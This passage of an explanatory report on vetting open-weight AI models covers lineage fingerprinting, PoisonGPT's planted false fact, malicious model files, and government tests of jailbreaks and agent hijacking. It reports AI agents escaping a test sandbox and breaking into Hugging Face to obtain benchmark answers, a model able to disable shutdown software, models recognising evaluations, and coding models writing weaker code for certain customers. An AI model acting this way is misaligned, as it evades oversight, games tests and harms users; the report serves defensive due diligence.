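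Cursor's customers could not have used this tool because they never had Composer 2's weights. Another company, VAIL, compares models by running each one on the same fixed text and recording the scores it gives to possible next tokens. VAIL's software uses these scores to build a linear approximation of how the model turns inputs into scores. The model's fingerprint is a list of the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches or shrinks inputs in certain directions. A customer could use this method through an API only if the API returned enough of the scores, and many APIs don't.

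### What Cisco found in NVIDIA's models

In August, Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL tried both methods on Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA built many of these models on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama, and others on weights it had trained itself. A buyer going by the label could wrongly assume that they are American throughout. NVIDIA documents each model's origin, so the researchers could check their results against known answers.

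For each Nemotron model, they calculated what share of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. They used the 15 most similar models from a catalogue of 184 with Cisco's kit, and the 100 most similar from a catalogue of 1,159 with VAIL's method.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share, comparing weights | Average Qwen share, comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
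| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

When the researchers compared weights, the models with a Qwen base had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as Qwen's share of the catalogue would predict (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). The ratio was 1.89 when they compared outputs (1.53 to 2.24). The three groups also fell in the expected order under both methods, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, showed no excess of Qwen neighbours.

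This is good evidence that a parent's traces can survive further training and a new name. It is less helpful to a buyer with one suspicious model, because the results are averages. A share of 20.9% means about three of the 15 nearest models, compared with about two by chance. In the comparison of outputs, the share ranged from 0% to 54% for models with a Qwen base and from 1% to 38% for those with NVIDIA's own weights, so a model at 25% could belong to either group. The researchers do not treat similarity alone as proof of descent. In a summary of the study, Cisco advises firms to ask vendors for lineage records and, when those are incomplete, to use fingerprints to decide where to investigate further.

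The middle row of the table shows that NVIDIA's own models resembled Qwen more than expected in their outputs but not in their weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, though the study couldn't rule out other explanations, such as the contents of the two catalogues.

### Training data and the distillation advisory

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can transfer abilities without copying weights. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports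 that, according to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic had made similar accusations in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*. How much the companies gained is less clear. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

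The advisory creates little direct legal risk for a firm that adopts one of these models. The agencies said the Chinese companies had violated the American developers' terms of use, and addressed their three recommendations to American AI developers, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Terms of use are a contract with the account holder. A retailer does not enter into that contract by downloading Kimi, so a claim against it for breach would be hard to sustain. A copyright claim might fail because US law requires human authorship, which a model's answers may lack.

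Trade-secret law is a more plausible risk. In the United States, a firm can be liable for using a secret if it knows, or should know, that someone else obtained it improperly, and a public advisory makes it harder for the firm to claim it didn't know. But a court might not accept that answers available to any paying customer are secret.

Sanctions could affect adopters sooner. In July the US Treasury secretary said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Uren. The Entity List mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, so a listing alone would not stop a firm from using a model file it already had. Treasury sanctions can prohibit payments and contracts, so a cloud company that needs an agreement with Moonshot to host K3 would be much more exposed than a retailer that downloaded K2.5 for free. The cloud company's customers could also lose their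 service.

The original training data raises a separate copyright question. Jewitt and colleagues point out in their 2026 audit that US courts have disagreed on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. They consider the law more settled when a firm distributes a model inside an application, because courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences. For most adopters, breaching a licence clause they haven't read is probably a bigger legal risk than distillation.

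### What a known ancestor tells a buyer

If researchers discovered that Kimi K2.5 wrote insecure code for a certain type of request, users of Composer 2 and 2.5 would know what to test. They would still have to run the test, because Anysphere used about three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as had gone into its base, and that training could have removed the flaw, left it unchanged or made it worse.

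Knowing which base model a model was built from can also help a reviewer find accidental and context-dependent flaws before anyone reports them. The reviewer can look up the base model's documentation and other people's tests of it.

Knowing a model's lineage narrows the list of people who could have planted a backdoor in it, but does not show whether anyone did. For Composer 2, that list includes staff at Moonshot and Anysphere, and anyone who tampered with either company's training data. Cursor's customers learned from Fynn's discovery whose training they had inherited, but not how that training had affected the model.

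## PoisonGPT and the checking of downloaded model files

Unlike Cursor's customers, a firm that downloads a model can check whether its file is the one the developer released. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed why this matters. They edited an open model to state one false fact and uploaded it under a name almost identical to the real developer's.

### One false fact about the moon

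The model was GPT-J-6B, which has about 6 billion weights and comes from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin changed it with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for altering a single fact. ROME takes one table of weights, W, and adds the product of a column b and a row a:

W′ = W + ba

This has the same form as a LoRA addition, but with one column and one row instead of eight of each. For an input list of numbers k, the table's output is now Wk + b(a·k) instead of Wk. The method sets a so that a·k is 1 when the text is about the "first man who landed on the moon" and close to zero for most other subjects. It sets b to push the output towards "Yuri Gagarin". The edited model named Gagarin, who was the first man in space, as the first man on the moon, but answered another question correctly.

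The researchers uploaded this model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI but didn't reveal that the model was rigged, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers went public.

Huynh and Hardouin also ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups. They report that the models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%, but do not give the scores. They conclude that any site that accepted the original model based on this test would have accepted the edited one too.

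The edited model could easily pass ToxiGen because an error about the moon landing has little to do with recognising hate speech. A general-knowledge benchmark might not have been much better at revealing the edit. If one question in 10,000 concerned the first man on the moon, the edit would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. A history teacher who asked the model that question would have noticed the error immediately. The demonstration is good evidence that an overall score can hide a single planted error, but not that testers could never find one.

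Comparing the file with EleutherAI's would have shown that the weights had been edited, without anyone having to ask the model about the moon. But if an EleutherAI employee had made the same edit before release, the two files would have matched. File checks can show whether a file is the one the developer released, but not whether the developer released a sound model.

### How opening a model can run a program

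Some model files can harm the computer that opens them, regardless of how the model answers. Many older model files use pickle, a format from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include calls to almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a command that downloads a program or copies passwords, and it runs as soon as someone loads the file.

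Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file contains a short index and the weights, so loading it only requires copying numbers into memory. Hive Security explains that loading such a file cannot run code. PyTorch, a popular AI software library, also has a setting that makes it load only weights from older files. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a joint guide to supply-chain risks from NCSC-NZ and other cybersecurity agencies, says these methods rarely have significant downsides.

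But a downloaded model is usually a folder that contains other files besides the weights. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the model's configuration file directed the loading software to Python files written by the attacker, which ran if the user had turned on an option to trust code from the site. Safetensors would not have prevented this, because the Python files ran before the software read any weights. The retailer can protect itself by leaving that option off, or by having an engineer read the code first and then load the model on an isolated machine with no passwords on it.

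An AI agent had built and uploaded the fake model, and had accidentally published its operator's keys when it tested the program on itself. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories (the folders in which users publish models) the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. But five hours after the first upload, the same account had posted a second malicious "model" that contained no weights, and Hugging Face's checks had raised no warning.

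An earlier fake reached many more people. In May, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and contained malware that stole browser passwords and cookies. The repository had about 244,000 downloads and had briefly topped Hugging Face's trending list, according to AI Shield Daily's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Delivers Infostealer Malware* (2026). Automated systems also download models, so the number of people affected may be much smaller than that.

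### What malware scanners catch

A malware scanner reads a file without running it. For a pickle file, it can list the functions the file would call and flag any that start programs or open network connections. It can also search every file in the folder for fragments of known malware.

An attacker can get past the scanner by using a dangerous function that isn't on its list, or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't read. The agencies cite 2025 research that found people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sites without triggering the sites' security checks. They also warn that malware can be hidden in pieces among the weights, where ordinary antivirus software may not look, although other code then has to reassemble and run it. They say it is hard to verify how well the newer model scanners work, and advise buyers to assess them before relying on them.

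False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 uploads are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 malicious uploads and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its warnings will be correct. After investigating many false alarms, staff may be tempted to approve flagged files without checking them. The scanner will also miss five malicious uploads, so files that pass the scan still need isolation and the other checks.

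### Hashes and abandoned account names

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 binary digits. Changing a single weight changes about half of those digits. Finding a different file with a given hash by guesswork would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number. If the retailer's file has the same hash as EleutherAI's, the retailer can be confident the two files are identical.

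A model's name does not guarantee that the download is the original model. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's own name, and many programs use that combination to download models. If an owner deletes the account, somebody else can register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name. Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 call this technique model namespace reuse, in a report of the same name.

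It can also affect a model that has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old address to the new one. SC Media reports that the redirect stops working if a stranger takes over the old account name and uploads a model with the same name. Programs that still use the old address then fetch the stranger's model without interruption, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

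Unit 42's researchers took over some abandoned names to show that an attacker could use them to deliver malicious code. They also found models with abandoned names in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues, so getting a model through a large cloud company did not remove the risk. The researchers reported the problem to all three companies, but Unit 42 says the danger remains for any firm that fetches models by name alone.

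The retailer can defend against this with little effort by recording the hash of every file when it approves a model and keeping its own copy. If someone else later takes over the account and replaces the files, the new files will have different hashes and the retailer's software can block them from loading. This doesn't help a firm that first downloads the model after the takeover, because it has no earlier hash to compare.

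### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Account takeovers affect one model at a time. In July 2026, intruders got into the systems of Hugging Face itself, which many firms rely on for both model files and the hashes used to check them.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production infrastructure through a malicious dataset. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards off. The models escaped from the test environment through an unknown software flaw, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and broke in to get them.

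Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes two ways into its systems, both through the software that processes uploaded datasets. One used commands hidden in a template that the software filled in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

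Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site) in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its later timeline states that the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test and its solutions.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a review found no unauthorised changes, and the company's published software packages matched their expected hashes. noze also noted in late July that no independent forensic investigator had publicly confirmed the findings, although both companies had brought in outside specialists. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that someone could have had the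 access to ship unauthorised software even if none was shipped.

The intruders were apparently looking for test answers and had no known reason to alter anyone's model, but a saboteur with similar access might have tried to.

### Why the hash should come from somewhere else

A saboteur who gains control of a model-sharing site can replace a file f with an altered file f′, and the displayed hash H(f) with H(f′). When the retailer downloads f′ and compares its hash with the one on the page, the two match. The comparison can still reveal a damaged download, but it is almost useless against someone who controls the page.

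The retailer needs a hash that the saboteur couldn't change, such as one on the developer's own website or one the retailer recorded before the attack. A firm that had recorded hashes in June 2026 could have used them to check Hugging Face's reassurance for the models it used.

A digital signature reduces this dependence on the site. The developer creates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private, then uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but the saboteur, who doesn't have the private key, can't produce a valid one.

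Model signing can cover the whole folder by signing a list of the hashes of all its files. If someone adds a malicious script or changes the configuration, the folder no longer matches the signed list. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key approved exactly these files.

The retailer still has to know whose key it is using. The people behind "EleuterAI" could have signed their model with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. If the retailer gets the public key from the compromised site, the saboteur can replace the key too. If an intruder alters the weights on the developer's machines before anyone signs them, the developer will sign the altered version.

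### What the NSA and its partners advise

The agencies' joint guide is a March 2026 revision of an Australian publication. The partners that helped revise it include the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026).

Much of the guide's advice would fit easily into a retailer's existing security work. It recommends trusted suppliers, safe file formats, hashes and signatures, and an AI bill of materials. It also advises firms to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to repeat that process for each new version. The guide includes questions for vendors, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?"

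The agencies are clearer about backdoors than NIST's Generative AI Profile, because they describe a hidden trigger inside the model. But they also say that malicious changes can be hard to detect "before testing", which is too optimistic if it implies that testing will reveal them. ToxiGen did not detect PoisonGPT's false fact, and a trigger that no tester thinks to try is harder to find than the question about the moon that exposes that fact.

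They are more careful about hashes and signatures. In a passage on datasets that they also apply to models, they note that these methods only verify that a file matches its source and don't cover changes made before publication. They hope better records of a dataset's history will fill this gap.

They also suggest reproducible builds, in which the developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare hashes. This works for much ordinary software. Huynh and Hardouin argue that it is practically impossible for large language models, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights, and repeating the training would often cost too much. They proposed instead a cryptographic certificate that ties a model to the data and code that produced it, and Mithril was building an open-source tool for this. Such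 a certificate would make it much harder to swap the training data secretly, but someone would still have to check whether the data was clean.

File checks extend due diligence beyond accidental flaws because they can detect deliberate tampering with a model after its release. They cannot detect what the developer or its training data put into the model before then. If one of the developer's employees had trained the model to approve any refund request containing "copper heron ledger", the retailer could download it in a safe format, scan it, match its hash and verify its signature, all with correct results, and the chatbot would still approve the fraudsters' refunds.

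## The US government's tests of DeepSeek and later open-weight models

Once a firm knows that it has the developer's own file, it still has to run the model to learn how it behaves. On 30 September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published one of the most thorough public examples of such testing. CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight models, which had spread quickly that year.

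### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The results therefore describe the models a buyer would download. DeepSeek's own API might have given different results, because a host can add filters.

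Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a burglary. A jailbreak words a request to get round the refusal, for example by presenting it as a scene in a novel. When the centre used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection on an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email it has to summarise. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The underlying rates were high, which matters to a buyer because 12 times a tiny risk may still be tiny.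 For attacks aimed at stealing two-factor login codes, Ticong gives figures of 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for the American models.

To measure political slant, the centre asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the inaccurate or misleading claims that matched the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. DeepSeek's models produced four times as many such claims as the American models did. This would matter far more to a firm that summarises news than to the retailer with the refund chatbot.

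The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

### What changed in the later evaluations

CAISI went on to evaluate newer open-weight models, but the tests it published varied from one evaluation to the next.

| Model | Results published | General ability | Hijacking | Refusals | Political slant |
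|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking only | No | Hacking only | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking had a clear context-dependent flaw, a political slant that varied with the language of the question. CAISI asked it political questions in four languages and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points it agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed most of the slant.

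The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the risk of relying on benchmarks chosen by the developer. By DeepSeek's figures, the model roughly matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using benchmarks it had committed to in advance. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Public questions may have leaked into V4 Pro's training data, which could explain the smaller gap on GPQA-Diamond, but the two benchmarks also measure different skills.

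CAISI published no jailbreak results with that evaluation. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports that its testers' jailbreaks got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better on security. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks tried on the model succeeded. CAISI then ran a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

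Its refusals were less consistent. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building working attacks on software. Testing only the first kind of request would have made its refusals seem more reliable than they were.

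*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, reports the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3. The weakness is a bigger worry for the public than for the retailer, whose chatbot has no tools for attacking other computers.

### How a firm could run a smaller version

The retailer can't match the centre's staff or private benchmarks, but it only has to assess one product. It should test the model exactly as customers will use it, with the same host, quantisation, instructions, filters and tools, because small choices can matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The centre also ran a quantised version because Z.ai appeared to serve it to its own users.

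CAISI reproduced some of the developer's published scores before relying on its own results, to rule out mistakes in the test set-up that could look like faults in the model. The retailer could do the same with one public benchmark.

The retailer needs its own material for the main tests. Past conversations, with extra ones in Polish, will show how often the chatbot gets refunds and dates wrong. The retailer should also write a few hundred requests that the chatbot ought to refuse, such as to give out another customer's address or refund an order that doesn't exist. Some should be blunt and others polite, because GLM-5.2's refusals depended so much on wording. Testers can then repeat the requests with several public jailbreaks. They should read the answers as well as count how often the model complies, because a jailbroken answer may contain nothing useful.

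Hijacking tests need a simulated workplace. CAISI has used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that includes a mock bank, office, travel service and Slack workspace. The retailer could build something similar around a fake order database. An engineer would hide instructions in customer-written text that the chatbot reads, such as the reason for a return, and count how often the chatbot proposes a refund it shouldn't. The engineer would also need to go beyond publicly known attacks. CAISI reports that new attacks developed for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

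The engineer should choose the most effective attack on one set of conversations and measure its success rate on another, as CAISI does, so that lucky results on the first set don't inflate the measured rate. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and the engineer tries each one on 20 conversations. A given attack has about a 7.5% chance of succeeding at least three times, so the chance that at least one of the 31 does is 1 − 0.925³¹, or about 91%. The attack with the best result would then appear to work at least 15% of the time, three times its true rate.

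The retailer should write down its pass marks before anyone sees a result. Alongside its limit on wrong refund amounts, it might require zero hijacked refunds in 300 attempts. Otherwise, a team that has already spent three months on a model will be tempted to decide that four hijacked refunds are tolerable. If the model fails and the engineers fix it, they should test it on new cases, because the fix may work only on the 300 attacks they have seen.

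### Why the tests must follow fine-tuning

Nearly all of the retailer's 20,000 training conversations show a helpful employee doing what the customer wants. Fine-tuning on them teaches the model to go along with requests, which can weaken its refusals.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured this effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%. Both models are old, and newer ones may hold up better, but a firm can find out only by testing its own model.

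Training a model on a narrow set of flawed examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading models, includes an experiment on this effect. A retailer training a model on old customer conversations would therefore have reason to remove any in which staff misled customers about their rights.

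The retailer can measure the effect of its own fine-tuning by sending the same 200 forbidden requests to the model before and after. Suppose the base model wrongly complies with 6 and the fine-tuned model with 18, because fine-tuning changed 14 refusals to compliance and 2 cases of compliance to refusals. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The retailer could add examples of proper refusals to its training data and fine-tune again. It could then rerun all the tests, since the new examples might also make the chatbot refuse legitimate refunds.

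### Which flaws such tests find

Behavioural tests measure how often a model fails in ways the testers thought of. They are very good at finding weaknesses that are not hidden. Testers could discover that a common jailbreak worked on R1-0528 94% of the time without knowing anything about the model's training, and a test of only 50 requests would have revealed the problem.

CAISI found Kimi's slant because it asked questions in Chinese. A coding model that wrote weaker code for certain users could still do well on a benchmark that never mentions the user. A clean test result is almost no evidence about whether a model has hidden triggers.

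### Whether the comparisons are fair

In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek with four models from only two American companies, and three of the four were closed. Other choices might have made DeepSeek look better, though the 94% figure is alarming by any comparison. CAISI describes a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.4% against DeepSeek V3.1 and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A model's country of origin would have been a poor guide to these results. A buyer can avoid relying on CAISI's choice of models by testing those on its own shortlist.

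In the security tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American closed models ran with system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests, while the open-weight models ran without them. CAISI did this because a firm that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model gets no such safeguards unless it adds them. The comparison is therefore realistic for a firm that adds none, but it doesn't show how well GLM-5.2 would do behind a good filter. The retailer can check this by installing one and running the tests again.

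The government's interest in the result is harder to dismiss. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and says its duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It did release draft guidance later that month, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

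The centre's findings don't always favour American companies. It reported GLM-5.2's good results on hijacking, and found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone with enough computing power can also download the same weights and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones. A government can still influence an evaluation just by choosing what to test and which result to put in the headline.

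Developers also have a stake in test results. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), though Concordia AI says that DeepSeek had no power to change the findings and that the two agreed the fee in advance. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. Buyers can be more confident that a weakness is real if both American and Chinese testers find it.

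### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in use because it can tell the two apart. Test messages are often tidier than real ones, and a test may ask for help with one crime after another, which is unusual in real use. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for a benchmark's answers, so they had evidently detected that they were being tested.

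In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline scored 0.92. The study shows that models could often recognise tests, but not how much this changed their behaviour.

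A model that detects it is being tested would most likely look safer than it is, so detection casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. If R1-0528 detected signs of a test and still complied with 94% of malicious requests, a buyer has little reason to expect it to behave better in use.

The retailer can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by basing them on real messages, keeping the spelling mistakes and using believable order numbers. After launch, it can compare the chatbot's error rate in sampled conversations with the rate in the tests. If the live rate is clearly higher, the tests were not realistic enough, either because the model recognised them or because customers ask about different things.

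## Coding models that wrote weaker code for some users

Most of the retailer's tests vary what customers ask. A tester can also keep the request the same and vary who it is for. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies published such tests on coding models. Each reported that at least one Chinese model wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. The House committees used such findings in their report.

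Insecure code contains a vulnerability, a mistake that an attacker can exploit. For example, a web shop might let any logged-in customer read other people's orders by changing a number in the page's address. The shop still works, so a developer who uses it normally will probably notice nothing wrong.

All three companies varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Coding tools often use it to describe the firm or project, so it can easily show who the model's code is for.

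### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It also wrote 121 system prompts, which all began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Nearly all of them went on to describe a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent every task with every prompt five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. It ran DeepSeek-R1's weights directly, as CAISI did.

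A second language model judged each response on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 of the responses on the same scale. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it works out to 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write any code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed.

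CrowdStrike saw much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A buyer who traced that model's weights would have found that they came from an American model. The behaviour apparently came from R1's answers alone.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials, while its technical appendix counts 3,389. Only 1,016 of those produced code that the firm scored for vulnerabilities, because the models refused many requests.

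Four of the eight tasks were to write a new program, three were to add a feature, and one was to list the flaws in a program where the testers had planted ten. Booz Allen used CrowdStrike's opening sentence with 27 endings, four of which named harmless customers such as a local restaurant, and repeated key tests up to 15 times.

The main result comes from asking five models for an internal administration console, first with no customer named and then for a US government agency. With the agency named, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, MiniMax M2.5's by 20% and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest score of the five, below Claude's.

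Booz Allen gives no confidence intervals, so it's hard to tell how much of this is chance. Suppose each model wrote 15 consoles for each customer, and the neutral ones averaged one flaw each. An increase of 130% would mean about 35 flaws instead of 15, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. An increase of 20% would mean 18 flaws instead of 15, which could easily be chance. On these assumptions, only the Qwen3-Coder result would be hard to explain by chance.

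The firm also wrote five longer personas, whose results are much harder to interpret. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer with no further description. The American one works for a defence contractor on classified systems, must meet government security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". If a model wrote different code for the two, the cause could be the country, the security standards or the longer prompt.

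Booz Allen tested refusals with a better design, using pairs of requests from US agencies that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia, such as tools to detect Chinese or Russian hackers. It reports that the Chinese models refused the requests about China and accepted those about Russia "in all cases". This doesn't match its own chart, which shows average refusal rates on China-related tasks of 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi, 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude.

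Booz Allen describes its results as a snapshot from a single experiment and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It nevertheless calls for a ban, in government and critical infrastructure, on the Chinese models it tested. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and would gain if more buyers had to prove that their models were trustworthy.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

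*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) is an October 2026 study from Hirundo, a company that edits models to remove unwanted behaviour. It describes repeatedly asking a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights to build the same web service, where users could register, log in and store a private piece of text. The model wrote 190 programs for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese defence contractor, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral prompts, half of which named a football fan club and half of which named no one.

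Hirundo tested each program on BaxBench, a public benchmark that launches ready-made attacks, instead of using a language model as a judge. It counted a program as hackable if at least one attack worked.

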